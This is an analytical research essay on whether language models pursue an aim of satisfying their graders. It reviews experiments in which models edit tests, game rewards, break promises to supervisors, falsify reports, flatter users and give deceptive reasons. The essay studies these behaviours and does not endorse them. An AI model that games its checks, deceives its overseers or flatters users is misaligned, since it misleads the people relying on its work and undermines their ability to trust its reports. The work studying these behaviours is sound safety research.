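The spread of distortion from one behaviour to another doesn't by itself favour either hypothesis. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game its reward on coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The model might have acquired an aim of exploiting whatever scores it, or training might have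 strengthened something that the two behaviours share.

One result counts against the idea that the model's aim is to please the user. Parikh found that adding "right?" to a stated preference made GPT-5.6 Luna agree less often, whereas a model that aimed to please should have agreed at least as often. That aim could explain the result only if the model took "right?" as a request for an independent opinion, and we have no other evidence that it did.

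It is unclear which of the two tends to result from ordinary training. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that reasoning explicitly about reward could help a model apply what it learns on one kind of task to another, so varied training might favour it. The comment also allows that training might instead favour narrower drives, because they could make the most effective strategies in each setting easier to learn.

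### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test is to change what a model believes about its reward, without rewarding it for anything new, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe that work as closely related to their own, which contrasts the preferences of a model's grader (whatever scores its output) with those of its users or developers.

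An experiment used the method by which Slocum and colleagues planted false beliefs about cakes, which trains models on documents written as if a claim were true. One copy of a model learned from documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership insists on honesty. A second copy learned from documents with these two preferences swapped. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

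Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. Højmark and colleagues did this with two snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. For the late snapshot, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. Further training on reward widened the gap from 16 points to 78. A similar gap opened up in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

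The two copies of the late snapshot had the same history of reward and differed only in what they had learned about the grader. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke its promise far less often than the model had before reading the documents, while the other copy stayed near the original rate. Habit alone doesn't easily explain this difference, but we would expect it of a model that aims to satisfy its grader.

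The late snapshot might have been better at absorbing documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training compared with that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law, but the influence of those three relative to one another changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected them all.

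Newer models may also represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 showed internal signs of thinking about graders without writing this down, and that these signs grew over training. When Anthropic weakened the representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

This is good evidence that training on reward can produce an aim, but it comes from coding and agentic tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about graders on tasks that resemble its training but rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat. If so, the assistant's reply about the quarrel would come from habit, even if the same assistant had an aim when it wrote code.

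Researchers could test this by giving two copies of an assistant different beliefs about what graders and users want. They might train one copy on documents in which graders reward agreement about credit cards while users prefer frankness, and train the other on the reverse. If the first copy became much more sycophantic about credit cards than the second, that would strongly support the aim hypothesis for the kind of topic Anthropic studied.

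### Models built to have an aim

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to have a known aim. They instructed an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to act on behalf of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had the reasoning in those runs rewritten to remove the instruction and present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and trained the model on the result.

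On short programming exercises, the test correctly identified whom each of the three models aimed to please. For instance, when the grader and users swapped preferences about how to write a list, the grader-pleasing model's style shifted by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think that it had learned its aim less well than the others, and that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Pleasing the user is the aim most relevant to sycophancy, and the test could easily miss a weak version of it in an ordinary model.

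Models like these show that training can instil an aim and that a test can detect one. But the researchers chose what to instil, so these models aren't evidence that ordinary training instils an aim, just as Slocum's model isn't evidence that ordinary models are wrong about baking. Smith and colleagues add that establishing a purpose-built model's motives involves much the same difficulties as establishing an ordinary model's. Højmark and colleagues concede that their small amount of training probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. By Thormann's standard, however, even a shallow disposition to do whatever the model thinks the grader wants could count as an aim.

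Redwood Research trained two models in a way that is closer to ordinary training. It rewarded them for coding solutions that passed automatic tests, without giving them written examples of pleasing a grader, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's way of writing lists followed the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Since editing tests has nothing to do with how one writes a list, the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than a trick for passing tests. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that similar training can produce aims of very different strength.

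### Do uneven errors reveal an aim?

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a model's aim from its mistakes. They gave 16 models lists of facts about who can contact whom and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. Some chains were complete, and others were missing one link. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model whose only aim is to be correct should do equally well on both, since chains of the same length are equally difficult. Their "intention score" is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones.

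After the model had answered the long question, they also asked a shorter one about the same missing link. If a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, they take this as a sign that it knew the truth when it gave the wrong answer. Both scores tended to rise as the chains grew longer. Each model's errors had a stable direction. For example, o3-mini tended to deny connections that existed, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to assert connections that didn't.

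Wu and colleagues say such lopsided errors are enough to infer a hidden, goal-directed intention. They grant that neither score alone can confirm deception, but treat high values on both as strong evidence of it. This resembles Bermúdez's inference from selective bias to an intention and has the same weakness, because other causes can produce the same pattern.

Suppose a model has no hidden goal but overlooks the gap in a long chain 40% of the time. It will be right about every complete chain and 60% of broken ones, which gives an intention score of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If it overlooks the gap only 5% of the time in the shorter question, and the two answers are independent, it will get the long question wrong and the short one right in 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of cases. As chains get longer, gaps become harder to spot and both scores rise. A model that lost its place and assumed people had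 no contact would make the opposite errors.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the general objection that asymmetric errors can come from limited ability or from how a model represents the problem. He adds that nothing in the experiment shows how misleading the user would benefit the model. The short question doesn't reveal what the model believed earlier, because asking it changes the text the model is working from.

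He proposes a better test, which varies whether a false answer could mislead anyone. Two open models played a trader who had acted on an inside tip, and a manager called Amy asked whether the trader had received non-public information. Gemma 4's preference for denying it was 33 points higher when Amy didn't already know the truth, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points higher. The size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question, ranging for Gemma from 59 points with one wording to 8 with another.

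Shkolnikov also gave the trader the objective of maximising returns, and this made both models more inclined to conceal the tip. The increase appeared even when concealment would forfeit the gains, at 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. If the models had been pursuing the stated objective, the instruction should have made them more honest in that case. He describes this comparison as exploratory, partly because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell short. Still, it suggests that instructing a model to pursue a goal can change its behaviour in ways that don't serve the goal.

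He also argues that even a model that conceals things because doing so would mislead someone may not have an objective of its own, since the objective could have come from the prompt or from training. Requiring an objective with some other origin is reasonable for calling the model an independent agent, but the aim hypothesis doesn't need that requirement. An aim can guide behavior wherever it came from, just as Carlos's fear of failing his driving test can guide what he does.

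### Arguing towards a settled answer

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes seem to argue for a conclusion they had already reached. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) produced this behaviour by training a small model, Llama 3 8B, with rewards for recommending immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones. They then gave it written principles that favoured waiting. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to support the immediate payoff. When the researchers rewarded waiting and wrote principles against it, the model twisted those instead. A model rewarded for complying with harmful requests justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would anger people and so help combat racism.

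Another model scored how strained the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its scores were within one point of a human rater's in 46 of 50 examples. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, but the trend appeared in all five settings. The models defended whichever option past training had rewarded, even though their current instructions opposed it, so a habit explains the result at least as well as an aim of their own.

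Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured answer A, and trained a classifier on the models' internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the hint would change its answer, about as well as a separate language model that read the whole argument afterwards. The hints changed answers much more often on commonsense questions than on algebra.

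Such a model need not intend to reach the suggested answer. People also argue for conclusions they reached because of something other than the evidence, as Don did about the referees, and Mele's account explains this without an intention. Howe and Carroll likewise point out that written reasoning can faithfully record a process that was itself biased. A rationalisation shows that something besides the stated reasons influenced the answer, but that could be a hint or a past reward rather than an intention.

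Even when a model clearly has a goal, it may not intend the distortion. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees in a simulated office. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and other agents pressed the two employees' agents for reasons. Of the 135 agents running on openly available models that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false. Taraz and colleagues note that this makes it debatable whether the agents knew they were deceiving anyone. On a deflationary account, Carlos is in much the same position.

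### Beliefs about what pays

An aim of getting good ratings would be present in every conversation, just as the mother's wish was equally strong for her son and for her health. By itself, it gives the assistant no reason to treat quarrels and history differently. The difference has to come from what the assistant believes about its judges, so we have to ask why it believes that agreement gets good ratings on one topic and not on the other. Jurjako raised the same difficulty for intentions when he asked why a person's reasons lead to an intention only in some cases.

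Such beliefs most likely come from training. Suppose judges preferred agreement to correction 60% of the time in conversations about quarrels and 20% of the time in conversations about history. A model with an aim could learn these rates and act on them. But the same choices would also make the reward for agreement about 0.4 higher than the reward for correction on quarrels and about 1.4 lower on history, so a model with no aim would also learn to agree more about quarrels and less about history. On topics that the training covered, the two hypotheses therefore predict much the same pattern, and both depend on the judges' preferences being uneven.

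Beliefs can also come from the model's own inferences, which are harder to foresee. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach their model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, that EU law required a certain way of writing lists. The documents didn't mention the leadership's preferences, but the model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Someone who knew the model's aim but not this inference couldn't have explained the change.

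An aim would still explain how quickly the late snapshot of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed, which past reward alone does not. Højmark and colleagues can also explain why one copy broke its promise and the other kept it, because they supplied the documents each copy learned from. Nobody has comparable evidence of what Claude has learned about how judges rate advice on relationships or religion, or of whether any such belief affects its answers.
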